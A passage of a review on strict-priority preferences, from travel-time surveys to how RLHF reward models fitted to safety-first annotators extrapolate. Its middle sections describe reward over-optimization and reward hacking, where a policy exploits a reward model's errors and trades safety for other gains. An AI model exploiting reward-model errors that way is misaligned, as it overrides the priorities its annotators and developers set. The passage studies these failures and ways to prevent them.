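A Danish survey of car drivers and a later Swedish survey come close to that comparison. *Investigating the distribution of the value of travel time savings* (Fosgerau, 2004) analyzed 17,020 choices by 2,197 Danish drivers between a faster trip and a cheaper one. Each choice implied a price per hour saved, up to 201 kroner (about €27). At the highest price, an estimated 13% of drivers still chose the faster trip. The survey's designers had selected the prices to cover the likely average value of time, not every driver's value.

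Fosgerau fitted 16 probability distributions to the drivers' values of time. The best-fitting ones gave means from 59 to 96 kroner an hour. They differed mainly in what they implied about the 13% of drivers whose values lay above the tested prices. Formal tests rejected all 16 distributions, so this range does not set reliable limits on the mean.

*Catching the Tail* (Börjesson, Fosgerau and Algers, 2012) analyzes the Swedish survey, which used essentially the same design as the Danish one but raised the highest price to €50 an hour. About 90% of the Swedish travelers valued an hour at less than €25, so around 10% would have looked strict if prices had stopped there, close to the Danish ceiling, but almost nobody looked strict at €50. If that 10% had truly put time before money, they would have paid €50 as readily as €25. Börjesson and colleagues infer that most of the Danish drivers who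 seemed unwilling to trade valued an hour at between €25 and €50.

This is strong evidence about time and money, but it compares samples from two countries and does not test the Danish drivers over the wider range. Researchers commonly discard respondents who never trade, but Börjesson and colleagues argue that this is a mistake in the Danish case because it removes people who have genuine preferences and the highest values of time.

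In *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, Cairns and van der Pol (2004) asked 203 university students to choose between future health states that differed in timing and duration. After the first choice, a web questionnaire repeatedly changed the trade-off based on the student's previous answer. Only one student never traded timing against duration. Many more might have appeared to have strict priorities if the questions had been fixed. But the repeated questions could also have led some students to think they should eventually change their answer, in which case the result would understate how many had strict priorities.

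Widening the range does not always make strict priorities disappear. In *Dispositions for Lexicographic Preferences of Environmental Goods*, Rosenberger, Peterson and colleagues (2001) asked people to choose between public goods, private goods and sums of money. The sums ran from $10 to $700 in one version of the experiment and from $10 to $9,000 in the other. Some respondents in both versions made choices that could reflect strict priorities, though a sum above $9,000 might still have changed some of those choices. Rosenberger and colleagues also measured attitudes to nature and concluded that people who see its protection as a moral duty tend not to make trade-offs.

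So the subject of the choice probably matters. Travelers trade time for money every day, and few may object to doing so at the right price. More may object to trading away safety or the environment. Killi and colleagues cite a 2005 travel study by Cantillo and Ortúzar in which safety was the main attribute that had to meet a threshold, while time and tolls mattered more in the trade-offs that followed. A finding about travel time may therefore not apply to a buyer who puts safety first.

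Testing a wider range of trade-offs can reveal a finite exchange rate but cannot prove that none exists, because each loss the buyer accepts only sets a lower bound on the rate. If the machine buyer once refuses to give up 40 grades of output for one grade of safety, the refusal might be a mistake. A buyer who errs 10% of the time has a 65% chance of refusing at least once in ten such choices. The analyst therefore has to repeat these choices and check whether refusals become more common as the loss grows, as they would under a finite exchange rate, or stay at the error rate.

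Direct tests of extrapolation are scarce. The Swedish survey and the follow-up questions to students show that many people who appear strict will trade under other conditions, but neither study tested whether a weighted model fitted to a narrow range predicts the same people's choices on larger trade-offs. Busemeyer and Wang's generalization test requires this kind of comparison. Without it, a seemingly strict decider's reversal point is only calculated from the fitted weights, and nobody has observed whether the decider would change their choice there.

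## What this means for reward models trained on human choices

A developer who trains an AI system to score well on a reward model runs a larger risk than an analyst who mispredicts sales of one extreme machine, because the training searches for whatever gets the highest score. If the annotators put one attribute first but the reward model allows trade-offs, that search can go past the reversal point.

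### From comparisons to a score, and from a score to behavior

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read a prompt and two responses and pick the better response. The developer then trains a reward model r, typically a language model with a last layer that outputs a single number, to minimize the Bradley–Terry loss:

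loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))).

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and the sum runs over all comparisons. This is the log loss of the logit model, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum.

In the next stage, the developer adjusts the language model that writes the responses, called the policy, to maximize

expected reward − (1/β) × KL.

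KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the starting model. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's responses, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(β × r). If two responses start out equally likely and one scores 2 points higher, the odds in its favor become about 7 to 1 at β = 1 and 22,000 to 1 at β = 5. Halpern and colleagues point out that strong optimization can therefore magnify errors that looked minor when the developer trained the reward model.

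### Which results carry over to neural networks

The loss still has no minimum when the comparisons are separable. If a network predicts every comparison correctly, doubling the weights of its last layer doubles every gap in reward and lowers the loss.

The largest-margin result applies to a reward model if the developer keeps the network's internal features fixed and trains only a linear last layer, which Halpern and colleagues treat as a convenient special case. But the margins are then measured in those features, which may not correspond to attributes such as safety or output. If the developer trains all the layers, the features change along with the weights, and the theorem for linear models no longer determines the exchange rate. Training also often stops long before it reaches any limit. For example, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*,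 trained their reward models for a single pass through the data.

A neural network can also represent priorities that a weighted sum cannot. If safety comes in whole grades, the score

safety + output / (1 + output)

puts safety first however high output goes, because the second term keeps rising but never reaches 1. No weighted sum of safety and output can do this when output has no upper limit. So a reversal point is not an unavoidable feature of single scores, and what matters is which score the training finds.

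One common type of network, the finite ReLU network, cannot reproduce strict priorities over an unlimited range of output. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. Suppose its inputs are safety and output, and output grows while safety stays fixed. Beyond some point, the score follows a single straight line. If the line slopes upward, the score eventually exceeds that of any given safer machine. If the line is flat or slopes downward, a machine with more output no longer scores higher than an equally safe machine with less.

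This argument does not show how soon the line begins, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that it begins almost immediately. They trained ReLU networks on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. If a network learned the score above perfectly for outputs from 0 to 4 and then continued in a straight line, the line's slope would be 0.04 per grade. An output loss of more than nine grades would then outweigh one grade of safety.

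Xu and colleagues proved their theorem for very wide two-layer networks trained with squared loss rather than the Bradley–Terry loss, although their experiments also covered deeper networks. They also showed that ReLU networks can extrapolate correctly if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction. That result is of little use here because no linear function represents strict priorities over an unlimited range.

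Other types of unit behave differently. Networks built from tanh units, which level off at both ends, extrapolated well in Xu and colleagues' experiments when the true function had the same shape. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that the theorem does not automatically extend to the smooth units now in use. For example, the measured GELU network diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit levels off on one side.

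Language models also take text as input rather than grades for safety and output, and most rescale their internal values before the last layer, which keeps the score from growing without limit. A bounded score can still put the attributes in the wrong order. Simple ReLU networks have been measured to extrapolate in straight lines, but it is only an inference that a reward model built on a language model will let other attributes outweigh its annotators' first priority in the same way.

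### Why optimization finds the errors

The reward 5 × safety + output makes no errors on machines graded from 0 to 4 for safety and output. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 of a design program's proposals are spread evenly over these 25 ordinary machines, and the remaining one has a safety grade of 2 and an output grade of 34. The best ordinary machine, with 4 for both, gets a reward of 24, and the unusual one gets 44. Its 30 extra grades of output add more to the reward than its two missing grades of safety take away, but the buyer would choose any machine with a safety grade of 3 or 4 over it.

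The reward misranks fewer than 1 in 1,000 randomly drawn pairs of proposals, so a holdout test would probably not reveal a problem. In best-of-N, the program draws N proposals and keeps the one with the highest reward. The table shows how often it keeps the unusual machine, along with the usual figure for the KL of best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N.

| Proposals drawn | KL | Keeps the unusual machine |
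|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 99% |

The reward model is the same in every row. A more thorough search finds the model's one error more often, and the hit rate on random pairs does not predict this.

Machine learning researchers describe the same problem as a shift in distribution. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well a model predicts preferences on the training distribution and on the optimized policy's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this shift may cause standard RLHF to miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. That matches Busemeyer and Wang's point about holdout choices, since more comparisons from the old distribution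 add no information about the new one.

In a 2023 study that Aouad and colleagues summarize, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the resulting decline, known as over-optimization. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained other reward models on its choices. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar patterns across model sizes and methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

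None of this shows that strict priorities cause over-optimization. A reward model can fail for many other reasons, such as learning that annotators tend to like long answers. The gold models also give each response a single score, and nobody designed them to put one attribute first. The experiments show that optimization exposes errors outside the training distribution. The theory of fitted weights implies that a reversed priority is one of those errors, but measuring it would require annotators with known priorities.

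Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, read both responses and write a verdict instead of computing a score for each. Their design doesn't require a fixed exchange rate, so they could in principle apply a priority rule step by step. Even then, a model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons would not establish how well a policy trained on its verdicts performs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) credits this distinction between accuracy and policy performance to several earlier evaluations.

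### A simulated cancer treatment

Hüyük and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew the decider's priorities and optimized against the rewards they had fitted. A simulated clinician decided at each of 20 time steps whether to give a patient chemotherapy. Each dose shrank the tumor but lowered the patient's white blood cell count, which started at 8 and would have settled near 2 under constant treatment. The clinician's first priority was to keep the average count at 5 or above, and the second to make the tumor as small as possible.

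The researchers generated 1,000 courses of treatment from clinicians who took the best action about three times in four. They drew 1,000 pairs of courses and labeled each pair according to the true priorities, with some random error. They used these labels to fit a single reward, which was a weighted sum of blood count and tumor size, and their priority model, LORI, which has two ordered rewards. They tested both on 1,000 further preferences and repeated the experiment five times.

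| | Single reward | LORI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test preferences | 89.1% ± 0.6 | 92.4% ± 2.7 |
| Preferred to the clinicians' own treatment | 65.7% ± 1.2 | 71.5% ± 3.8 |
| Optimal treatment preferred to it | 82.4% ± 0.5 | 62.0% ± 16 |

A difference of about three percentage points in accuracy grew to 20 points once the researchers optimized against the rewards. A learned policy as good as the optimal one would score 50% in the last row. The single reward improved on the clinicians, who made many mistakes, but fell well short of the treatment they were aiming for. Its results hardly varied between repetitions, as expected if the shortfall came from the form of the reward rather than an unlucky sample.

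LORI's results varied widely. If the 16 points are a standard deviation, the standard error over five repetitions is about seven points, so the advantage is roughly three standard errors. This is reasonable evidence of a difference, but it doesn't give a good estimate of its size.

The design also favored LORI. Hüyük and colleagues chose a ground truth based on priorities and generated the labels with LORI's own preference model. The true first priority was also capped, since a white blood cell count above 5 brought no further benefit. LORI's reward functions had an adjustable cap, but the single reward was strictly linear, so it kept rewarding increases that the clinicians no longer cared about. Some of the 20 points may therefore come from the missing cap rather than the missing priority. Testing a single reward with a cap would have separated the two explanations.

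In a second version of the experiment, the true preferences followed a weighted sum, with weights of 0.8 on blood count and −0.2 on tumor size. The single reward and LORI then predicted preferences about equally well, at 97.0% and 96.9%. LORI's policy came out slightly ahead of the supposedly optimal one, whose treatment was preferable in only 45.9% of comparisons. No policy can have a higher expected reward than a true optimum, so this result suggests that the way the researchers trained or compared policies can shift these percentages by several points. That shift is small next to the 20-point gap in the first version.

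### When annotators disagree

Developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators, who may follow different rules. Suppose 60% of a panel always choose the safer machine, and the other 40% accept a loss of up to 2.5 grades of output for each grade of safety. If one machine is one grade safer but 30 grades worse on output, only the 60% choose it. The split is the same when the output gap is 300 or 3,000 grades, so a majority vote of this panel picks the safer machine however much worse its output is.

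A single linear score fitted to the pooled choices does not. Suppose every annotator picks the wrong machine 10% of the time, and the panel sees equal numbers of the pairs (1, 4), (1, −4) and (0, 1) from the earlier examples. The safer machine wins 58% of the (1, −4) comparisons, and the fitted weights are about 1.46 for safety and 0.324 for output, so one unit of safety counts as much as about 4.5 units of output.

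| Output loss for one grade of safety | Safer machine: model | Safer machine: panel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54% | 58% |
| 5 | 46% | 58% |
| 10 | 14% | 58% |
| 20 | 1% | 58% |

A panel of only strict annotators with the same error rate gave an exchange rate of 17. Adding the minority lowers the reversal point to the edge of the tested range. The mixed panel consists of two groups that both have clear preferences, but under the logit model, a 58% majority implies that the two machines are nearly equal in value. A small increase in output is then enough to reverse the predicted preference.

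One comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish these two situations. Halpern and colleagues give the example of an even split, which could come from an indifferent population or from one divided into halves with strong opposing preferences. They report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell such populations apart under mild conditions.

The pooled score can reverse the majority's preference even if the reward model can give every option its own score. In that idealized case, with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers an option to a random alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) derived this for annotators with hidden differences, and Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to the logician Ernst Zermelo in the 1920s.

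The effect appears with just three machines. Machine A has a safety grade of 1 and no output, while B and C both have a safety grade of 0 and output grades of 30 and 20. If the annotators make no errors, 60% of them choose A over B and 60% choose A over C, so A's Borda count is 0.6. B is chosen by 40% against A and by 100% against C, so its count is the average, 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to B. Adding more machines like C would raise B's count even though no annotator's preference between A and B would change.

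Developers often replace each pair's votes with the majority's choice before training. With free scores, options are then ranked by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), and A comes first. With a linear score, however, the majority's labels are identical to those of one error-free strict annotator, so the largest-margin weights are again 5 and 1. Majority voting therefore removes the distortion caused by pooling but not the problem of extrapolation. It also discards the views of the 40% minority, and fitting methods cannot determine whether it is fair for a bare majority to impose its priority on every trade-off.

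Restricting the form of the reward can cause worse errors. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and others that, for some populations and sets of responses, a linear reward ranks one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second. This happens because the same weights must fit all the comparisons, so many comparisons along one direction can outweigh a unanimous preference along another. Later work extended the result to richer families of rewards. The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in practice.

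### Limits on how far the policy may move

The usual safeguard against over-optimization is to limit the policy's KL divergence from its starting model. According to Aouad and colleagues, researchers broadly agree on this approach. Limiting KL helps in the machine example, where best-of-10 rarely keeps the unusual machine but best-of-5,000 nearly always does.

But a KL limit restricts changes in probability without changing how the reward model ranks the options. Suppose the design program is allowed a KL divergence of up to 3.2 from its starting distribution, which is just enough for it to propose the best ordinary machine every time. The policy with the highest expected reward under this limit proposes the unusual machine about half the time, because that machine's reward of 44 is high enough to make using most of the allowed divergence on it the best choice. With a limit of 0.6, the best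 policy still proposes the unusual machine about 7% of the time, up from 0.1% at the start.

How tight the limit should be depends on how much the comparisons reveal. Aouad and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gain in true reward over the starting model:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K is the KL limit, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, more optimization cannot raise the bound. The recommended limit grows with log M.

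The test of the formula used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons. Much smaller reward models were then trained on those labels, and the best gold reward each achieved was measured on 128 new prompts. Without noise in the labels, √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak. For the smallest model, log M fit almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the peak clearly grew slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

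Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, so comparisons give no information about responses that nobody compared. A reward fitted for the machines does predict how untested machines will score, and those predictions all err in the same direction. The formula therefore can't be used to find a KL limit that would protect a strict priority. Aouad and colleagues propose testing human preferences and full policy training next.

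### Bounded attributes

If output really cannot exceed 4, the reward 5 × safety + output has no reachable reversal point. Developers can sometimes create such a bound, for instance by capping the score for a lower-priority attribute.

This is a good answer when the bound is real and the comparisons reach it, but a language model's responses have no natural top grade for helpfulness.

Risk weakens the answer further, because an AI system often has to choose between actions with uncertain results, and it does so by expected reward. With weights of 5 on safety and 1 on output, a 10% chance of losing one grade of safety lowers expected reward by 0.5, and a certain gain of one grade of output raises it by 1. The system takes the risk, even though the same reward ranks every pair of machines whose grades are certain in the buyer's order. Because probabilities vary continuously, expected safety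 can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so no finite weight is large enough for someone who puts expected safety first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives a condition under which no single reward can represent preferences over sequences of decisions, and uses an ordered list of utilities instead. Comparisons between machines whose grades are certain do not reveal whether the buyer's priority extends to small risks, so a developer has to find that out before deciding that the reward is wrong.

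### Fresh comparisons

If the policy produces machines unlike those in the data, the developer can ask annotators about the new machines and retrain the reward model. For a strict annotator and the linear reward, with tie pairs one grade apart, the largest-margin exchange rate still exceeds the largest output loss tested by only one. Suppose the policy produces machines that are 30 grades better on output, and annotators compare them with machines one grade safer. The new exchange rate is 31 grades of output per grade of safety. The retrained reward ranks all the tested machines correctly, but a machine still scores higher than another if it is one grade less safe and 32 grades better on output, or two grades less safe and 63 grades better.

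Each round corrects the errors exposed by the previous policy and moves the reversal point just beyond the new range. The process ends only if output has an upper limit or the policy cannot reach any further. This calculation assumes a linear reward trained to its limit, and a neural network's reversal point could move by more or less.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF on small language models. In each of four rounds, they used a gold reward model to compare the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, then trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the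 latest ones.

The improvements leveled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimization remained with every method. Restarting each round from the original model was most reliable, because policies that had already over-optimized were hard to repair. The results support collecting fresh comparisons, but they come from a simulated labeler with a single score, so they don't show how quickly fresh comparisons would correct a reversed priority.

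Reweighting old comparisons avoids the cost of collecting new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* gives more weight to the comparisons that resemble the current policy's responses, and reports a higher final reward than standard RLHF. However, reweighting can only help where the old data contain relevant examples. If they include no comparisons between machines with an output difference of 30, reweighting can't show which machine the decider would choose.

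### Should a strict priority be extrapolated?

So far, a reward in which other attributes can outweigh the priority attribute has counted as an error. This assumes the annotator would keep the same priority however large the gain on other attributes. But an annotator with hundreds of pairs to label may compare safety first, and stop there if one option is safer, only because this is quick. Hüyük and colleagues cite Drolet and Luce (2004), who link avoiding trade-offs to cognitive load. If annotators would accept a tiny loss of safety for an enormous gain elsewhere once they had time to think, a reward that allows this trade when the gain is large enough is closer to their considered view than one that never allows it.

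This is a serious objection to treating every observed priority as permanent. The Swedish survey makes it more plausible, because almost none of the travelers put time before money at every price. But it is a weak defense of the fitted reward. The exchange rate of 5 reflects the largest output difference in the test pairs, and a busy annotator whose actual exchange rate was 50 or 5,000 would have produced the same labels. Even if a reversal point exists, the fitted reward may place it far from its true value.

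In other cases the priority is deliberate. Annotators may see it as a moral duty, as some participants in Rosenberger and colleagues' study did, or a developer may instruct them to put safety first. A reversal then contradicts what the annotators or the developer intended, however large the gain. A developer who has chosen such an order can also build it into training, as *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does with a hand-set ranking of reward functions.

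The labels look the same in all these cases. Response times may help distinguish them, since Halpern and colleagues note that they can carry information about the strength of a preference. But a quick choice could reflect either a shortcut or an easy decision, so speed alone would not identify the annotators who would keep their priority on reflection. Until someone asks annotators directly about the extreme trade-off, both a reward that reverses their priority and one that never does rest on an assumption about their answer.

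## Choice designs and models for priorities that may be strict

Each time the machine buyer refuses to give up safety for output, the choice sets a lower bound on the exchange rate. A choice would set an upper bound only if the buyer took the less safe machine for its output.

The three choices (1, 4), (1, −4) and (0, 1) include no accepted trade, so they show only that the exchange rate is above 4. The rate could be 5, as in the largest-margin weights, 14.5, as in one of the penalized fits, or infinite. An analyst who reports a fitted rate should report this interval with it, for example "fitted rate 5, choices consistent with any rate above 4". Readers can then see that a forecast for an output loss of six grades comes from the fitting method and not from the buyer's choices.

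Linear programming finds the bounds when there are several lower attributes. If quietness is the third attribute and the choices are (1, −4, −4), (0, 1, −4) and (0, 0, 1), the fitted weights of 25, 5 and 1 give exchange rates of 5 between safety and output and 25 between safety and quietness. The choices imply only that the first rate is above 4 and the second is above 20.

Errors make the bounds uncertain, because a single refusal might be a mistake. Suppose the buyer takes the safer machine in nine of ten repetitions of (1, −4). If the true rate were below 4, the buyer would prefer the other machine and choose the safer one less than half the time, so the probability of choosing the safer one nine or more times would be about 1% at most.

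Small samples often leave such intervals. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, fitted a separate logit model to ten choices about energy policy from each of 822 people. For 642 of them, the model gave at least one choice a probability of 0 or 1. Cao and colleagues call this overfitting, but separable choices would also produce such probabilities. So for many of these people, ten choices probably put limits on the exchange rates without determining them.

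### Questions that narrow the interval

The most direct way to raise the lower bound is to ask about larger losses. The analyst can start with (1, −8) and double the output loss after each refusal, so that eight refusals raise the bound from 4 to 1,024. If the buyer refuses at 32 and accepts at 64, the exchange rate lies between those values, and a question at 48 halves the interval.

One such question can distinguish the priority rule from the logit model as well as hundreds of ordinary ones. For the buyer who errs 10% of the time, the fitted logit model gave the safer machine a 4% probability of being chosen in (1, −40), when the true probability was 90%. If the buyer takes the safer machine there, that choice is about 22 times as probable under the priority rule as under the model. In (1, −4), the probability is 90% under the rule and 85% under the model, so the analyst would need more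 than 300 repetitions, on average, to reach the same ratio.

Smaller steps on the priority attribute raise the bound without requiring unusual machines. A refusal in (0.25, −4), where the machines differ by an ordinary four grades of output, shows that the exchange rate is above 16. An acceptance is harder to interpret, because the buyer may have an exchange rate of 16 or less or may ignore quarter-grade differences. The pair (0.25, −1) separates these explanations. A buyer who weighs every difference and has an exchange rate above 4 would take the safer machine, but one who ignores quarter grades would take the machine with more output.

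The design also needs tie pairs. Without them, the analyst can't tell whether a buyer who never gives up safety puts it first but still cares about output, or doesn't care about output at all. Tie pairs with different output gaps, such as (0, 1) and (0, 4), also show whether mistakes become rarer as the gap widens, as the logit model assumes. If mistakes don't become rarer, the analyst needs a model that treats errors differently.

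Other attributes should stay the same within a pair, so that they cannot explain the choice. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers asked participants which features should matter in deciding who receives a kidney. They then picked two of those features and described two patients who differed only on them, with one feature favoring each patient. Participants also explained their reasoning, which can show whether someone compared the features or used only one.

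If researchers choose all the questions in advance, many will involve losses too far from the buyer's limit to help locate it. Researchers have developed adaptive methods, which choose each question based on earlier answers, for people who weigh attributes. Kohli and colleagues call for similar data-collection methods for lexicographic preferences.

### The limits of extreme questions

A buyer who has never seen a machine with an output grade of 1,000 may not believe it exists, or may suspect that something else is wrong with it. Refusing it would then look like a strict priority for safety. The answer also has no consequences for the buyer, since nobody will deliver either machine.

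An extreme option can even change the rule the analyst wants to measure. Kohli and Jedidi point out that the order in which people consider attributes depends on the range of levels. If a survey included "absurdly high prices", a consumer might reject those products at once, move on to another attribute, and come back to price later. Someone who puts brand first among ordinary laptops could then appear to put price first, and their answers, though sincere, would be poor evidence of how they choose among ordinary laptops.

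*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) cites evidence that people use different rules of thumb depending on the structure of a paired-comparison task. In some tasks they rely on one attribute, and in others they weight all attributes equally or by importance. A design made up entirely of difficult conflict pairs might therefore lead people to choose in a way they don't elsewhere.

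These problems are smaller when the questions stay within the range of the application. If no future machine will have an output above 10 and safety will still come in whole grades, the hardest pair that can occur is (1, −10). A buyer who reliably chooses the safer machine in that pair will also choose it in every other pair that can occur, whether the exchange rate is 11 or infinite, so the analyst does not need to ask about an output of 1,000.

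### Models that keep the priority

Sometimes the analyst has to forecast choices that involve larger trade-offs before anyone can ask deciders about them. Several models can predict that safety still comes first beyond the tested range, but only because they assume it does.

The simplest remedy is to keep linear weights and require them to meet the exact condition for the machines the model will be applied to. If safety stays in whole grades and output may reach 40, the exchange rate must exceed 40, so the analyst could set a minimum of 41. This works only if the analyst knows the future scales. An output of 60 or a half grade of safety would make the reversal possible again.

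Another option is to pass output through a function that levels off, as in the score already used to show what neural networks can represent:

score = safety + output / (1 + output).

A machine with a safety grade of 3 and no output scores 3. A machine with a safety grade of 2 scores less than 3 whatever its output. It scores 2.8 if its output is 4, 2.976 if it is 40 and 2.999 if it is 1,000.

This guarantee fails if safety has half grades. A machine with a safety grade of 2.5 and no output scores 2.5 and loses to the one with a safety grade of 2 and an output grade of 4. Multiplying the output term by 0.5 lowers the second machine's score to 2.4 and restores the right order. If safety is continuous, however, no multiplier is small enough. With a multiplier of 0.01, for example, four grades of output add 0.008 and outweigh a safety difference of 0.005. The model then guarantees only that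 a safety difference of 0.01 or more always determines the choice. That may be good enough in practice, and the model cannot produce circular preferences, as thresholds can, because it gives every machine a single score.

The tested choices do not determine how quickly the function levels off. With the output term 20 × output / (100 + output), the model also reproduces all 300 of the buyer's choices on the original scales. But this term can grow to almost 20, so the model ranks a machine with no output below one that is a grade less safe once the less safe machine's output exceeds about 5.3.

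Models with ordered rewards and thresholds, such as the LORI model of Hüyük and colleagues, score safety and output separately. For the buyer with a 10% error rate, we can set the safety threshold at half a grade and the consistency parameter α at 4.4, and assume no errors in comparing output. The model then gives the safer machine a 90% probability in (1, −4), and this probability doesn't change however large the output loss becomes.

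The table compares these models for the same buyer. The log loss covers equal numbers of (1, 4), (1, −4) and (0, 1), and the lower output grade in each pair is zero. The first three rows show each model's best fit, while the ordered rewards use the settings just given.

| Model | Average log loss, tested pairs | Safer machine, output loss of 4 | Safer machine, output loss of 40 | Better choice in tie pairs |
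|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 0.439 | 85% | 4% | 53% |
| Linear weights, exchange rate at least 41 | 0.442 | 88% | 51% | 51% |
| Bounded output | 0.407 | 82% | 79% | 66% |
| Ordered rewards | 0.437 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The buyer's actual frequencies | 0.325 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The two linear models fit almost equally well, but their forecasts for the large loss are 4% and 51%. The constraint worsens the fit only slightly, but it leaves output with almost no effect on the model's predictions in the tie pairs. The bounded model fits best of the four. Its fitted weights are 2.61 on safety and 1.32 on the output term, so safety keeps its priority at any loss without a constraint. That result depends partly on the choice of function, because the unbounded alternatives are hard to rule out with outputs of only 0, 1 and 4.

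The ordered rewards match the buyer in both the conflict and the tie pairs, but their log loss is close to that of the plain linear model. This is because they give the buyer a 99.9% probability of choosing correctly in (1, 4), when the buyer gets even this easy pair wrong one time in ten. Besides the risk of circular preferences, ordered rewards are harder to use for training an AI system because there is no single number to maximize. Hüyük and colleagues had to use a reinforcement learning algorithm designed for ordered objectives with thresholds. The number of rewards is less of a problem. Hüyük and colleagues argue that a few are usually enough, since a lower criterion matters only when all the higher ones are effectively tied.

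A simpler model is a hard constraint, which requires a minimum level of the priority attribute and then chooses by the lower-priority one. Hüyük and colleagues treat constraints as a special case of ordered objectives, in which the secondary goal counts only once all the constraints are met. This suits someone who wants enough safety, but the machine buyer always wants more. If the minimum is a safety grade of 3, and output decides between two machines that both meet it or both miss it, the model is wrong on 40 of the 300 original pairs and leaves 20 undecided. For instance, it predicts that the buyer will choose a machine with safety 3 and output 4 over one with safety 4 and output 3. These errors occur within the tested range, so an ordinary holdout test can find them.

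All of these remedies can also fail in the opposite direction. If the buyer has a steep exchange rate, such as 10, rather than a strict priority, a model that protects safety at any loss is wrong about (1, −40), while a linear model may be right.

### Declining to predict

An analyst who cannot justify any of these assumptions can use the interval directly and predict a choice only when every exchange rate in it gives the same answer. For the machine buyer, the analyst would make a prediction unless the safer machine gives up more than four grades of output per grade of safety. The analyst would therefore predict the choice in (2, −7), where the ratio is 3.5, even though nobody tested an output loss of seven, but would make no prediction for (0.5, −4), where the ratio is 8.

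If the output scale grows from 4 to 10, this rule makes no prediction for 93 of the 1,485 possible pairs and predicts the rest correctly. The 93 include every pair for which weights of 5 and 1 gave a wrong prediction or a tie. The analyst can then ask the buyer to choose between the machines in some of these pairs, starting with (1, −10). If the buyer reliably chooses the safer machine there, the lower bound rises to 10, and the rule can predict the other 92 pairs.

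The ratio rule assumes that each grade of output is worth the same. A buyer who valued the tenth grade far more than the first might give up two grades of safety for a large enough gain, despite refusing (1, −4). Abstaining also leaves someone to decide what happens to the undecided cases. In AI training, where optimization tends to push outputs beyond the tested range, those cases could become common. For text, a developer would first need a way to measure how much of each attribute a response gains or loses.

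### Comparing linear and priority models

An analyst can test whether a priority rule is adequate with the nested comparison that Kohli and Jedidi used to classify the laptop students. If the linear model does not fit significantly better than the most flexible priority rule, the analyst compares simpler priority rules with the flexible one and adopts a simpler rule if it does not fit significantly worse. The procedure adjusts the significance levels for the number of tests.

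In Kohli and Jedidi's simulations, the procedure picked the correct type of model in about 90% of cases. It needed many comparisons when the choices were noisy. With eight attributes and 20% of choices reversed, it correctly classified a respondent who weighed attributes in 35% of runs with 24 products, 65% with 32, 90% with 48 and 100% with 64. Holding out products to choose the model helped less than adding them to the estimation. With 24 products for estimation and 24 held out, the procedure was right in 50% of runs, compared with 90% when it used all 48 for estimation.

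Even with more products from the same range, the procedure would assign a priority rule to the buyer whose exchange rate is 10. It could reject that rule only if the trade-offs were larger, so the test is most useful after the analyst has widened the range.

### Learning the rule from choices

Recent work tries to learn how people simplify a decision as well as how much weight they give each attribute. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, used a two-stage model of choices between two kidney patients. The model first learns an editing rule for each feature, such as treating any number of dependents above zero as the same. It then adds up each patient's edited values and converts the difference between the two patients' totals into a choice probability.

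The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant in two studies, with 15 and 40 people, and to five simulated deciders who used rules of thumb. They held out 30% of each person's comparisons for testing. The main version of their model predicted 90% of the held-out choices in both studies, while logistic regression predicted 90% in the first and 89% in the second. For the simulated deciders, their model predicted 89% and logistic regression 85%. Their model was thus little or no more accurate for real people, but the rules it learned were informative. For one participant, the years of life gained from a transplant mattered only if the patient had no dependents, which a single set of weights could not express.

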